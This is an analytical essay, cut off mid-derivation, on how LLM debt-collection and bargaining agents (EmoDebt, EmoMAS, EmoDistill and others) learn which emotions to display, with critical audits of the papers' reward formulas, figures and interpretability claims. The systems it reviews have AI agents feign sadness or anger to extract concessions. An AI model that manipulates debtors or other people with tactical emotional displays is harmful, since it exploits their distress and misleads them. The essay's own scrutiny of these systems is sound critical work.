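# Learned Emotional Policies: Why They Resist Psychological Explanation and What Audits Can Show

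## Emotional policies, transition matrices and psychological explanation

An emotional policy is the rule an automated negotiator uses to choose which emotion to express next. A designer can write this rule by hand, but in a few recent systems the program learns it by negotiating many times and keeping what works. *EmoDebt* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a debt collector of this kind, which bargains with debtors over how soon they will repay.

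EmoDebt opens every negotiation in a neutral tone. In one of its learned versions, the next message is sad with a probability of 0.964. Suppose the program sends a sad message and then a neutral one. It drew "sad" at random from the "neutral" row of a table of probabilities, then drew "neutral" from the "sad" row, and nothing the debtor wrote affected either draw. Anyone reading the transcript will probably still see a motive, and think the collector wanted sympathy, got some, and returned to business.

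The terms for describing such a program come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and getting a score. The program is called the agent, and its policy is the rule that determines its next action from its present situation. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes deterministic policies, which give one fixed action for each situation, from stochastic ones, which give a probability for each possible action. EmoDebt's policy is stochastic. The score is called the reward. The learning method computes it from the outcome of a negotiation and adjusts the policy to raise it. EmoDebt's reward depends on whether the two sides agreed, how long the repayment schedule is and how many rounds of talk they needed.

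In EmoDebt, an action is the choice of an emotion label, a word that the program puts into a language model's prompt to set the tone of the next message. There are seven labels (happy, surprising, angry, sad, disgust, fear and neutral). The language model, either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini, then writes the message. A second language model plays the debtor, and a third checks whether the two have reached an agreement or broken off the negotiation. If neither has happened, the agent draws its next label and the exchange continues, for at most 30 turns. Long and colleagues also had GPT-5 invent the 100 debt cases, so the experiments involve no human debtors.

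### Reading a transition matrix

EmoDebt's policy takes the form of a transition matrix, a table with a row for each current emotion and a column for each next one. The entry in row i and column j is a conditional probability:

Pᵢⱼ = P(next emotion is j | current emotion is i)

Each row sums to 1 because the agent must express something next, even if only neutrality. Learning starts from the prior matrix below, shown in percentages. Long and colleagues set it by hand, citing psychological research on how one emotion follows another in people. Bayesian optimization, a search method, then adjusts the 49 entries.

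| From / to | Happy | Surprising | Angry | Sad | Disgust | Fear | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 30% | 15% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Surprising | 20% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Angry | 10% | 10% | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Sad | 15% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Disgust | 10% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Fear | 15% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
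| Neutral | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Each row of the table corresponds to a current emotion and lists the probability of each emotion that could come next. A neutral agent stays neutral with probability 0.20, moves to happy, surprising, angry or sad with probability 0.15 each, and moves to disgust or fear with probability 0.10 each. Every entry is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests that the values came more from judgement than from measurement. The rows for sad and fear are identical, so under the prior an agent's next emotion has the same probabilities after fear as after sadness.

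The table does not account for what the debtor said, how many rounds have passed, how far apart the offers are, or which emotion the agent expressed two messages ago. Under this first-order Markov assumption, the next emotion depends only on the current one. An agent that is neutral after an outburst has the same odds of moving to each emotion as one that is neutral after a cheerful message. The assumption applies only to the emotion label. The language model that writes the message receives the conversation so far, so it can adapt the wording to what the debtor said.

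*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a later system whose learning component also uses the debtor's emotion, the phase of the negotiation (early, middle, late or crisis) and whether the gap between the parties is small or large. Its table therefore needs 7 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 392 rows, compared with 7 in EmoDebt's.

With only one emotion to keep track of, forecasting several steps ahead is plain arithmetic. Take the chance that EmoDebt, following the prior matrix, is angry exactly two steps after being neutral. Any of the seven emotions could come in between. For each one, multiply the probability of reaching it from neutral by the probability of going from it to anger, and add up the results, here in the order of the columns:

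0.15 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.1425

The chance of anger after two steps is 14.25%, slightly below the 15% chance after one. The largest contribution, 0.0375, comes from the agent turning angry on the first step and staying angry. By the same arithmetic, the route in the opening example, from neutral to sad and back, has a chance of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, under the prior. In the learned version quoted there, the probability of the first step, from neutral to sad, rose from 0.15 to 0.964.

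Row entropy puts a number on how spread out a row is. For a row with probabilities p₁ to p₇ it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₇ ln p₇)

where an entry of zero contributes nothing. The result is 0 when the next emotion is certain and 1.946, the natural logarithm of 7, when all seven are equally likely. In the prior matrix the happy row is the most concentrated, at 1.687, and the average over all rows is about 1.88, so the agent starts out with only mild preferences. The four learned matrices that Long and colleagues report have averages between 0.482 and 1.023. Raising e to the entropy turns these figures into something more tangible: the prior's average corresponds to an even choice among about 6.5 emotions, and the lowest learned average to an even choice among about 1.6. Learning made the agent far easier to predict. Whether it left anything that a psychologist could recognise is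 a separate matter, and there Long and colleagues are pessimistic.

### The limitation Long and colleagues report

They call interpretability a key limitation of their approach. The learned matrices, they write, "are complex and resist simple psychological explanation". They see this "black-box nature" as an obstacle to deployment because regulators and ethical auditors need transparent and accountable decisions. An audit is a structured check of a system against stated requirements, by its owner or an outsider. Their complaint combines three questions that can have different answers: whether a person can read the numbers, whether anyone can explain them psychologically, and whether anyone can be held accountable for what the agent does.

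The numbers in EmoDebt's 7×7 table are easy to read. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability broadly as the ability to explain something or present it in understandable terms to a human. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already objected that the word covers several distinct ideas and that anyone who uses it should say which one they mean. The strictest of Lipton's ideas is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The table easily meets this requirement, since the two-step forecast above took seven multiplications. By this standard, EmoDebt's emotional policy is about as interpretable as a learned policy gets, and it would belong with the rule lists and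 decision trees that Saulières classes as understandable by their form.

Earlier in the same paper, Long and colleagues use "black-box function" precisely, for the unknown relation between the matrix's 49 entries and the reward. That relation cannot be read off the matrix, which shows that sadness follows neutrality 96.4% of the time but not why a collector with that habit should do well. The looser use of the term returns with EmoMAS, where Long and colleagues call the rationale for particular emotional transitions "only partially interpretable" and attribute this partly to neural components in the reinforcement-learning agent. By their own description, though, that agent is a lookup table that needs no neural network.

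A psychological explanation would tell us why a system acted as it did, in the terms we use to explain people. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people explain one another chiefly by what they believe and want. For example, the collector thinks the debtor can pay, wants a settlement this week, and so pressures her. Chalmers grants that an account of a system's algorithm may predict its actions better than talk of beliefs and goals, but such an account still doesn't explain why the system acted as it did, and it may miss generalisations. A transition matrix is this kind of account. By contrast, Lipton observes that humans have none of the transparency asked of models, yet we still explain each other's conduct.

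Accountability requires a different kind of explanation. Lipton discusses European rules that let people contest decisions made by algorithms, and concludes that a useful explanation would have to rest on falsifiable propositions and give people a way to challenge them and get the decision changed. A log of every label the agent drew and every message it sent could partly meet this standard, even if nobody knew why the labels worked. A persuasive motive can make accountability harder. Lipton gives the example of admissions decisions that institutions attributed to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality". Journalists and social scientists found that these attributions often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

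Doshi-Velez and Kim think that a system that performs well often needs no explanation, because its mistakes may have no serious consequences or people may trust it enough after long use in real applications. They think explanation is needed when there is "incompleteness", meaning that the formal statement of the problem leaves out something people care about. Debt collection fits that description well. EmoDebt's reward counts days and rounds, but has no term for the debtor's distress or for whether a show of sadness was misleading.

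### Three tests of a psychological explanation

Writing a psychological story about a transition matrix is easy, and Long and colleagues offer a few. For instance, they suggest that the agent moves from neutral to sad "potentially to elicit sympathy". Such a story explains the agent's behaviour only if the reasons it cites cause that behaviour and a reader can use it to predict what the agent will do and what effect a change would have.

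Prediction is the simplest to check. In a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, people are given an explanation and an input and try to work out what the system will do. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend tests of this kind because asking people whether they feel they understand reveals only their opinion. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which participants saw part of an agent's path, guessed its next action, read an explanation and guessed again. With explanations from the paper's own method, the odds of a correct guess were about 4 to 18 times those with explanations from two rival methods or with none at all. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the method's explanations and those written by human experts.

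Predictions are harder to score when the policy is stochastic. In the prior matrix, the most likely emotion after a neutral message is neutral again, with probability 0.20, so a reader who knows the matrix and always makes the best guess will still be wrong four times in five. It is fairer to ask readers to predict frequencies. But predicting them accurately is not enough to show that an explanation is psychological, because the matrix alone predicts them perfectly and contains no psychology.

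The causal requirement rules out more. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a readable description can correctly identify a system's internal state while misdescribing what that state does. They use intervention as their standard and illustrate it with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. When researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered Austin. They suspected an intermediate step representing Texas, so they suppressed that step and substituted one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. If their explanation had been wrong, the substitution would have exposed the error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also require explanations of neural networks to be causal and falsifiable.

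EmoDebt cannot have turned sad because the debtor mentioned losing a job, since the draw does not depend on the debtor. The sympathy explanation is more plausible, but it assumes that sad messages soften the debtor, that softened debtors settle sooner, and that the optimizer gave "sad" a high probability for this reason. An experimenter could swap "sad" for another label at the same point and see whether the debtor concedes less. Even a clear difference would leave doubt about the cause. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that several distinct features can each appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the true cause. A "sad" label might also make the collector's messages longer or its offers more generous, and either could bring agreement without any sympathy.

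Forecasting a change is the hardest of the three, and a medical example in Lipton shows why it matters. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, they would get less of it, and a prediction that was accurate under the existing treatment would no longer hold.

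Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a test called counterfactual simulation, in which people say what would have to change for a system to produce a different output. Gyevnar and Towers adapt it to learned agents. For EmoDebt, the sympathy account implies specific predictions. The 0.964 entry should lose its advantage against a debtor model told to ignore emotional appeals, and relearning the policy against that debtor should lower the entry. Someone who could predict such results in advance would have a psychological explanation of the policy, but Long and colleagues interpret their four learned matrices only after the fact.

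## How emotional policies are learned and how well they perform

EmoDebt learns its transition matrix by trial and error, without any model of what the debtor feels. It makes altered copies of the current matrix, tests them in simulated negotiations, and moves to the copy that looks most promising. Four related systems choose emotions by other methods: a hand-set payoff table, simulated evolution, a panel of three advisers, and learning from stored negotiations. Yunbo Long of the University of Cambridge is an author of all five, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

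### EmoDebt's search, step by step

The program first writes the 7×7 matrix as a list of 49 numbers, p. Only 42 of them can vary freely, since the last entry in each row follows from the other six. In the formulas below, g is the unknown function that turns this list into a reward r.

Each iteration of the search begins with 20 candidate matrices. The program draws every row of a candidate at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that sum to 1:

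new row ~ Dirichlet(10 × current row + 0.1)

The factor of 10 controls how closely the candidates resemble the current matrix, and the added 0.1 keeps every transition possible. Candidates can still differ substantially from the current matrix. For example, among those drawn around the prior's neutral row, the entry for sad averages about 0.15 with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so values of 0.05 and 0.25 are both common.

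The program then tests each candidate in a simulated negotiation. Long and colleagues used 100 cases, with debts of $20,000 to $50,000 that were between 32 and 359 days overdue. Their printed algorithm doesn't loop over these cases, however, so each candidate negotiates once and gets one reward. This test is noisy because the same matrix could produce a different sequence of emotions the next time, and the language models could word their messages differently.

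To make sense of the scores, the program fits a Gaussian process to all the matrices and rewards recorded so far. This statistical method predicts the value of an unknown function at any point and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It assumes that similar matrices earn similar rewards. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance:

k(p, p′) = σ² (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ)

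Here d is the distance between two lists of 49 numbers, σ² is the variance of the function, and ℓ is a length scale, which Long and colleagues set to 1. The rewards of two matrices then have a correlation of 0.48 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. This formula is the Matérn 3/2 kernel, but the settings that Long and colleagues list (ν = 2.5) belong to a smoother kernel, Matérn 5/2.

The last step picks one candidate by expected improvement:

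EI(p) = E[max(0, g(p) − g(p⁺) − 0.01)]

In this formula, p⁺ is the best matrix so far, and E is the average over the possible rewards under the Gaussian process, weighted by their probability. Rewards below the best so far count as zero rather than as losses, which favours candidates with uncertain predictions. Suppose one candidate's predicted reward is 0.2 above the best so far, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another's is 0.2 below it, with a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring the small margin of 0.01, the expected improvement is 0.20 for the first and 0.31 for the second, so the search moves to the second.

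Expected improvement is normally used to save effort by choosing which candidate to test. EmoDebt's algorithm tests all 20 first and applies the formula afterwards. If the Gaussian process treated every reward as exact, the expected improvement of each tested candidate would be zero, because the best reward so far would already be at least as high as its own. The choice therefore depends on how much noise the process allows for, and Long and colleagues do not list a setting for that.

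The chosen matrix becomes the centre of the next 20 candidates. The search runs for 10 iterations, or stops early after five in a row without an improvement of more than 0.1, so it tests at most 200 matrices. Long and colleagues state that the search is guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to the best possible matrix, but this holds only as the number of iterations goes to infinity.

### A reward that contradicts its description

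The printed reward has two cases:

r = −α · log(n) / d, if the two sides agree

r = −d_max, if they do not

Here n is the number of rounds, d is the agreed repayment period in days, α is a scaling factor and d_max is the maximum number of debt days. Long and colleagues describe the penalty for an agreement as the product of the days and the logarithm of the rounds, which would penalize slow repayment more heavily. However, their formula divides the logarithm by the days. With α = 1 and six rounds of negotiation, the formula gives a reward of −0.18 for repayment in 10 days and −0.018 for repayment in 100 days, so the collector gets a higher reward for the slower repayment. With the product, the rewards would be −17.9 and −179.

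With the product, again with α = 1, an agreement after six rounds would earn less than a failed negotiation if its repayment period were longer than 56% of d_max. In both versions, an agreement in the first round earns exactly 0, the highest possible reward, whatever its terms, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

Repayment periods fell sharply in the experiments, which suggests that the program used something closer to the description than to the printed formula. Long and colleagues have published their code, and anyone who wants to explain the learned matrices by the incentives behind them would have to start with that code.

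### EmoDebt's results

The table below compares EmoDebt with a "vanilla" collector, which uses the same language model without emotion labels. Collection time is the agreed repayment period divided by the creditor's target, so a value of 1 is exactly on target. Each cell gives the vanilla figure first and EmoDebt's second.

| Collector / debtor | Agreements | Collection time | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
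| GPT-4o-mini / GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% → 99.7% | 8.3 → 1.7 | 10.7 → 6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini / GPT-5-mini | 83.8% → 95.9% | 10.4 → 1.4 | 12.3 → 4.0 |
| GPT-5-mini / GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% → 69.3% | 11.8 → 5.1 | 11.2 → 5.9 |
| GPT-5-mini / GPT-5-mini | 55.5% → 72.7% | 9.7 → 3.7 | 8.7 → 3.9 |

EmoDebt did better in every pairing and on every measure, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Long and colleagues give vanilla success rates of 68.2% and 73.8% for the first two pairings in their text, but 88.2% and 83.8% in their table. The "+46.2%" in their introduction matches the relative gain from 68.2% to 99.7%. From the table's 88.2%, the gain is 13%. They also call the 46.2% an average over all pairings in one place and a peak in another.

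A row at the bottom of their table, labeled "Average Improvement", gives +31.1% for success, −86.5% for collection time and −67.5% for turns. These are the best results from single pairings, not averages. The success figure comes, within rounding, from GPT-5-mini negotiating with itself, and the other two come from the GPT-4o-mini collector facing a GPT-5-mini debtor. Averaging the four relative changes for each measure gives about 21% more agreements, 71% shorter collection time and 52% fewer turns, which are still large effects.

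Long and colleagues also ran the GPT-4o-mini pairing with the prior matrix frozen, so that the agent expressed emotions but learned nothing. It reached agreement in 83.4% of cases, with an average collection time of 10.2. The vanilla collector, which used no emotion labels, reached agreement in 88.2% of cases, with an average collection time of 8.3. The hand-set psychological matrix did worse on both measures than no emotion labels, though it shortened the talks from 10.7 turns to 7.2. Long and colleagues conclude that combining psychological priors with systematic search is crucial. Their experiment supports the importance of search, but they report no run that tests the importance of the priors by starting the same search from another matrix, such as one with all entries equal.

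The choice of language model mattered more than the emotional policy. A GPT-4o-mini collector without emotions reached agreement in 84% to 88% of cases, while a GPT-5-mini collector with a learned policy reached 69% to 73%.

Long and colleagues also leave unclear what kind of debtor EmoDebt beat. They designed it to withstand debtors who fake anger or distress to win concessions. In their experimental settings, they write that debtors used "vanilla behavior only", but shortly afterwards that the evaluation covered seven debtor emotions. The results table has no breakdown by debtor emotion, so it provides no evidence of how well EmoDebt withstands manipulation. They also don't mention a separate set of test cases, so it is unclear whether the learned policies would do as well on debts not used in the search.

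### EQ-Negotiator: a payoff table and a second rule

A collector can also choose its emotion based on the debtor's. In *EQ-Negotiator*, Liu, Long and Brintrup (2025) wrote a table of payoffs from 0 to 4 for every combination of a debtor's emotion and an agent's reply. The agent identifies the debtor's emotion and picks the reply with the highest payoff for itself. Joy in reply to joy has a payoff of 4, while anger has a payoff of 2. The agent therefore answers joy with joy, surprise with surprise, and fear with a neutral tone, and anger is never its best reply. For an angry debtor, surprise and neutrality tie for the highest payoff.

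A second rule applies when at least four of the debtor's last five emotions were negative. For each emotion e that the agent could reply with, the rule multiplies three numbers: the probability of moving to e from the agent's current emotion, the probability of the debtor's present emotion given e, and a weight that favours negative replies. This lets the agent show displeasure to a debtor who stays hostile. Liu and colleagues call this a hidden Markov model. In such a model, unobserved states produce observed events, but here the states are the agent's own emotions, which it already knows. Their experiments covered emotion recognition and sample dialogues, not negotiation outcomes.

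In a second paper, *EQ-Negotiator*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the payoff table and gave the model states that really are hidden: four strategic modes (cooperative, confrontational, distressed and strategic). The agent keeps a running estimate of which mode applies and picks the emotion with the highest expected value. They tested this version on EmoDebt's synthetic debt cases, with GPT-4o-mini as the debtor.

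Llama-7B, a small model, gained the most from EQ-Negotiator. It reached agreement in 40% of cases on its own and in 70% with EQ-Negotiator, while the three other collectors gained five points each. GPT-5-mini reached more agreements, but its collection time rose from 3.1 to 3.7 times the target. Against a debtor who always expressed fear, GPT-4o-mini did worse on every measure with EQ-Negotiator. Its success rate fell from 100% to 95%, its collection time rose from 2.4 to 3.1 times the target, and the talks took 5.7 rounds instead of 4.1.

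Long and colleagues say in their abstract that a 7-billion-parameter model with EQ-Negotiator recovers debt better and more efficiently than unaided models more than ten times its size. Against the ordinary debtor, DeepSeek-7B with EQ-Negotiator settled 80% of cases in an average of 9.4 rounds, while GPT-4o-mini without it settled 95% in 5.8. DeepSeek-7B did obtain somewhat faster repayment, at 3.1 times the target compared with 3.6 times for GPT-4o-mini.

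All these percentages are best treated as rough. Long and colleagues report averages over 50 cases, but one pass over 50 cases cannot give a success rate of 85% or 95%, since each case is worth two percentage points. Every rate in their tables is a multiple of five, which would fit 20 cases. Baselines also vary between papers. A GPT-5-mini collector with no emotional policy, facing a GPT-4o-mini debtor, reached agreement in 54.9% of cases in the EmoDebt experiments and 85.0% in Long and colleagues' experiments. The prompts or the choice of cases may have differed. This 30-point difference is larger than any gain in success rate that EmoDebt achieved.

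### EvoEmo: simulated evolution

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, use a 7×7 matrix like EmoDebt's but search for it by imitating natural selection. Their agent is a buyer haggling over a price. Its reward is zero if the talks fail, and otherwise

R = α · b / (1 + log e)

where b is the saving, as a share of the distance between the asking price and the seller's cost, and e is the number of rounds. The logarithm makes delay fairly cheap. A buyer who saves 0.40 in 6 rounds earns about the same as one who saves 0.50 in 12.

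Each policy in the population contains a set of emotion sequences, such as neutral, sad, sad, angry. The program runs a negotiation with every policy and then selects parents with a probability that grows exponentially with their reward. It cuts the parents' sequences at a random point, swaps the ends, and occasionally replaces an emotion with a random one. A few of the best policies pass into the next generation unchanged.

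The program turns the sequences back into a matrix by counting. If "neutral" is followed by any emotion 20 times across the sequences, and by "sad" in 12 of those cases, the estimate for the neutral-to-sad entry is (12 + α) / (20 + 7α), where α here is a small constant that keeps unseen transitions from getting a probability of zero. With α = 1, the estimate is 0.48. The program then blends this estimate with the old entry. EvoEmo's formal definition of a situation includes the price history and the dialogue, but the agent draws its next emotion using only the row for the current emotion, as in EmoDebt.

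Long and colleagues ran their experiments on 20 sales, priced from $50 to $5,000, from CraigslistBargain, a public set of bargaining scenarios. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, which made nine pairings. In all nine, buyers with evolved policies saved more than buyers with no emotion labels or with one fixed emotion, and close to 100% of their negotiations ended in a deal.

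Most of the improvement came early. After one iteration, the buyers saved 11.4% of the asking price and closed 90% of deals. After three iterations they saved 35.4%, and after five 41.7%, with every negotiation ending in a deal. Ten iterations brought no further savings (40.1%), though the negotiations became slightly shorter.

The form of the reward also affected the results. Buyers saved 40.5% in 7.5 rounds when the reward was savings minus rounds, and 39.4% in 5.8 rounds when it was savings divided by rounds. That is a 23% cut in rounds, which matches the table in *EvoEmo*, although the accompanying text gives 34.6%.

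These figures measure each policy's performance against the same seller model it was evolved against. Long and colleagues also tried several population sizes and rates of mutation and crossover, and reported results for the settings that worked best. With only 20 sales, some of the advantage may come from fitting the policies to those particular sales and seller models.

### EmoMAS: three advisers

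EmoMAS, the system with the 392-row lookup table, starts without a trained policy and tries to learn during the negotiation itself. Before each message it consults three advisers. One is EQ-Negotiator's payoff table, and another is the lookup table. The third is a language model that rates each emotion for psychological plausibility, fit with the current phase of the talks, and strategic value. A program called the orchestrator adds up their advice:

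Score(e) = w₁c₁(e) + w₂c₂(e) + w₃c₃(e)

Here cᵢ(e) is adviser i's confidence in emotion e, and wᵢ is that adviser's current weight. The orchestrator picks the emotion with the highest score.

The lookup table learns by Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimated value Q for each action a in each situation s and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 × [R + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

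The term in brackets compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′. If all entries start at zero, a reward of 1 raises the entry for the chosen emotion to 0.1. With the settings in EmoMAS, this makes the emotion about 2.7 times as likely as an untried one the next time the same situation arises. The situation may not recur for a while. The table has 392 × 7 = 2,744 entries, and a 30-turn negotiation can update at most 30 of them.

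During a negotiation, an adviser gains weight when it recommends the emotion that the orchestrator selects. This happens before the outcome is known, so an adviser can gain influence by agreeing with a choice that turns out badly. After a successful negotiation, an adviser also gains weight in proportion to its accuracy and to how well the collection went.

Long and colleagues tested the system on debt collection and three new tasks: agreeing on a date for surgery, calming disaster survivors while negotiating rescue times, and persuading students to go to bed. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in agreement when GPT-4o-mini played both sides.

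| Task | No adviser | Payoff table | Q-learning | Language-model judge | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 90 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 100 |
| Surgery | 86 | 45 | 40 | 46 | 84 |
| Disaster | 25 | 65 | 40 | 46 | 65 |
| Bedtime | 60 | 55 | 75 | 46 | 75 |

Single advisers often made results worse. In surgery scheduling, each one cut the success rate to roughly half that of a model with no emotional guidance. Combining them brought the success rate back to two points below the unguided model's, but took 16.9 rounds on average instead of 7.7. In disaster rescue, the payoff table alone did as well as all three advisers together. On debt, the advisers hardly changed the terms of the agreements, with an outcome score of 14.5 without them and 14.8 with them, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The abstract's claim that EmoMAS consistently surpasses all baselines is too strong.

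EmoMAS showed its clearest advantage when the simulated patient used deadlines and scarcity to pressure the surgery scheduler. It reached agreement in 50% of those cases, compared with 20% for the unguided model. It showed no such advantage against threats in the bedtime task, where the rates were 75% for EmoMAS and 76% for the unguided model.

### EmoDistill: learning from stored negotiations

The systems described so far choose an emotion and leave the wording to an unmodified language model. *EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains both the choice and the wording. A selector chooses among 28 emotions, including embarrassment, pride and curiosity, and a 7-billion-parameter language model learns to express the chosen emotion in a bargaining message.

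Both parts learn offline, from a fixed store of past negotiations. To build it, Long and colleagues had the language model Qwen3.5-Plus play both sides of 80 training cases 100 times each, with random sequences of emotions. That gave 8,000 negotiations for each of EmoMAS's four tasks. Each negotiation has a score:

R = Σ w(t) × (counterpart's concession − agent's retreat) ± 2

The final term is +2 for an agreement and −2 otherwise. Concessions and retreats are measured as shares of the gap between the counterpart's opening position and the agent's target. The weight w(t) falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at turn 30, so a debtor who gives up half the gap adds 0.45 to the score on turn 3 but 0.10 on turn 24.

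The selector learns from these scores by implicit Q-learning. It estimates Q(s, e), the value of expressing emotion e in situation s, and V(s), the value of the situation itself. When fitting V, it penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, up to nine times as heavily in the settings that Long and colleagues tried. This pulls V towards the results of the better emotions in the store, without requiring guesses about the value of emotions that nobody tried in that situation. The selector then chooses each emotion with a probability proportional to exp(β(Q − V)), so emotions that did better than expected for the situation become more likely.

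The expression model learns in two stages. It first imitates the best quarter of the stored messages, ranked by a combination of R and a score from Qwen3.5-Plus acting as a judge. It then trains on the judge's scores for individual messages, with a penalty for moving too far from what it learned in the first stage.

The main measure is utility, the percentage of the gap that the final agreement closes in the agent's favour. A failed negotiation scores zero. The table shows averages over 20 held-out cases per task. In the second column, the selector supplies emotions to an unmodified Qwen3.5-Plus.

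| Task | Untreated Qwen3.5-Plus | Selector alone | Untreated 7B model | Full system | Full training without emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 5.0 | 63.6 | 8.8 | 72.2 | 38.4 |
| Disaster | 15.0 | 5.0 | 37.9 | 30.0 | 64.2 |
| Hospital | 35.0 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 45.0 | 23.7 |
| Bedtime | 45.9 | 47.9 | 15.0 | 52.6 | 45.9 |

The selector greatly improved results in debt collection but made them much worse in hospital scheduling. There it reached agreement in 100% of cases, but its utility was 0.0 because it never moved the patient from their opening position. The success rate alone would have made this look like a perfect result. The outcome was arguably good for the patients, because the agent's target in this task is a longer wait for surgery. *EmoMAS* counts a shorter wait as the better outcome in the same set of cases, so the hospital results of the two systems are not comparable.

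The last column, for which Long and colleagues removed the emotion labels from both training and use, bears on the broader claim that emotions drive success in negotiation. Without the labels, utility fell from 72.2 to 38.4 on debt but rose from 30.0 to 64.2 in disaster rescue, the highest figure for any version on that task. These averages are imprecise because each covers only 20 cases. In hospital scheduling, the 95% confidence intervals are 23 to 67 for the full system's average of 45.0 and 14 to 56 for the untreated model's 35.0.

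The evidence is firmer for debt. On 100 additional cases against another model, DeepSeek-V3, the full system reached agreement 99% of the time with a utility of 65.1. It scored higher than six models trained by standard methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers, significantly so for four of them. But the policy's performance depended heavily on its opponent. Against a much smaller debtor model, Qwen2.5-3B, the full system's utility dropped to 13.3, below the 18.0 of the untreated 7B model. The selector paired with that untreated model scored 62.1, so the extra training in expression had become a handicap. In a separate tournament where trained and untrained agents played both sides, no pairing reached agreement in more than 15% of cases. Two untrained agents reached agreement in only 5%, so training can't fully explain the low rates.

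Two sample dialogues cast doubt on how EmoDistill records outcomes. In the first, the collector's target is 12 days. It fearfully asks for payment in 10 days, and the debtor proposes 159. The collector then angrily offers 45 days, and the debtor replies that this deadline "guarantees default" and asks for a middle ground. The printed dialogue ends there, after four messages, but Long and colleagues report a four-round negotiation that ended in agreement at 10 days and received the maximum score. They present it as the kind of sequence the selector learns to favour. In the second, the debtor proposes 152 days and the collector answers with a question, but the recorded outcome is agreement at 24 days, the collector's opening demand.

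In both examples, the recorded agreement matches a demand that the debtor had not accepted in the printed text. If the program that extracts the results sometimes mistakes a demand for a deal, the selector has learned partly from false successes, and the reported utilities contain the same error. Two examples are too few to show how often this happens, but someone with access to the stored negotiations could check a sample of the recorded agreements against the debtors' replies.

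## Why the entries of a learned matrix are hard to interpret

Long and colleagues show EmoDebt's four learned matrices as heatmaps, one for each pairing of collector and debtor, and give plausible psychological explanations for some of the entries. However, an entry can be large without having any effect on the debtor, and EmoDebt's search method makes this likely for many of the 49 entries in each matrix.

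### The published readings

| Collector / debtor | Average row entropy | Entries discussed | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini / GPT-4o-mini | 0.892 | none singled out | none |
| GPT-4o-mini / GPT-5-mini | 0.482 | neutral to sad, 0.964; angry to neutral, 0.782 | appeal for sympathy; controlled de-escalation |
| GPT-5-mini / GPT-4o-mini | 0.881 | none singled out | none |
| GPT-5-mini / GPT-5-mini | 1.023 | disgust to surprising, 0.569; disgust to happy, 0.405 | brief tactical signal, then a return to cooperation |

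Long and colleagues also describe patterns that several matrices share. The agent seldom moves to disgust, which they take as a sign that disgust is counterproductive in debt collection. Many other emotions lead to neutral and sad, which they call "hubs". Sadness often follows neutrality, and they suggest that this creates a collaborative atmosphere. They attribute the differences in entropy to the opponents, saying that the agent settled on "almost rule-like" pathways for one pairing and kept a more exploratory strategy for another.

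Some of these readings conflict. An agent that avoids disgust can't make much use of it as a tactical signal. And the most likely emotion after disgust in the last matrix is surprise, which isn't obviously cooperative.

### How often the agent uses each row

An entry matters only when the agent is in the emotion that its row describes. How much it matters follows from the definition of expected reward, J, which is the sum of every possible negotiation's probability times its reward.

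The probability of one particular negotiation is a long product. It contains one matrix entry for every change of emotion, along with the probabilities of all the messages that the language models wrote. If the agent moves from emotion i to emotion j a total of nᵢⱼ times, the entry Pᵢⱼ appears nᵢⱼ times in the product. Differentiating with respect to that entry multiplies the product by nᵢⱼ/Pᵢⱼ and leaves the language models' part alone. Adding up over all negotiations gives

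∂J/∂Pᵢⱼ = E[nᵢⱼ r] / Pᵢⱼ

where r is the reward. Now let Nᵢ be the expected visits to emotion i, counting only those after which the agent draws another emotion. The expected number of moves from i to j is Nᵢ × Pᵢⱼ, so the formula becomes

∂J/∂Pᵢⱼ = Nᵢ × Qᵢⱼ

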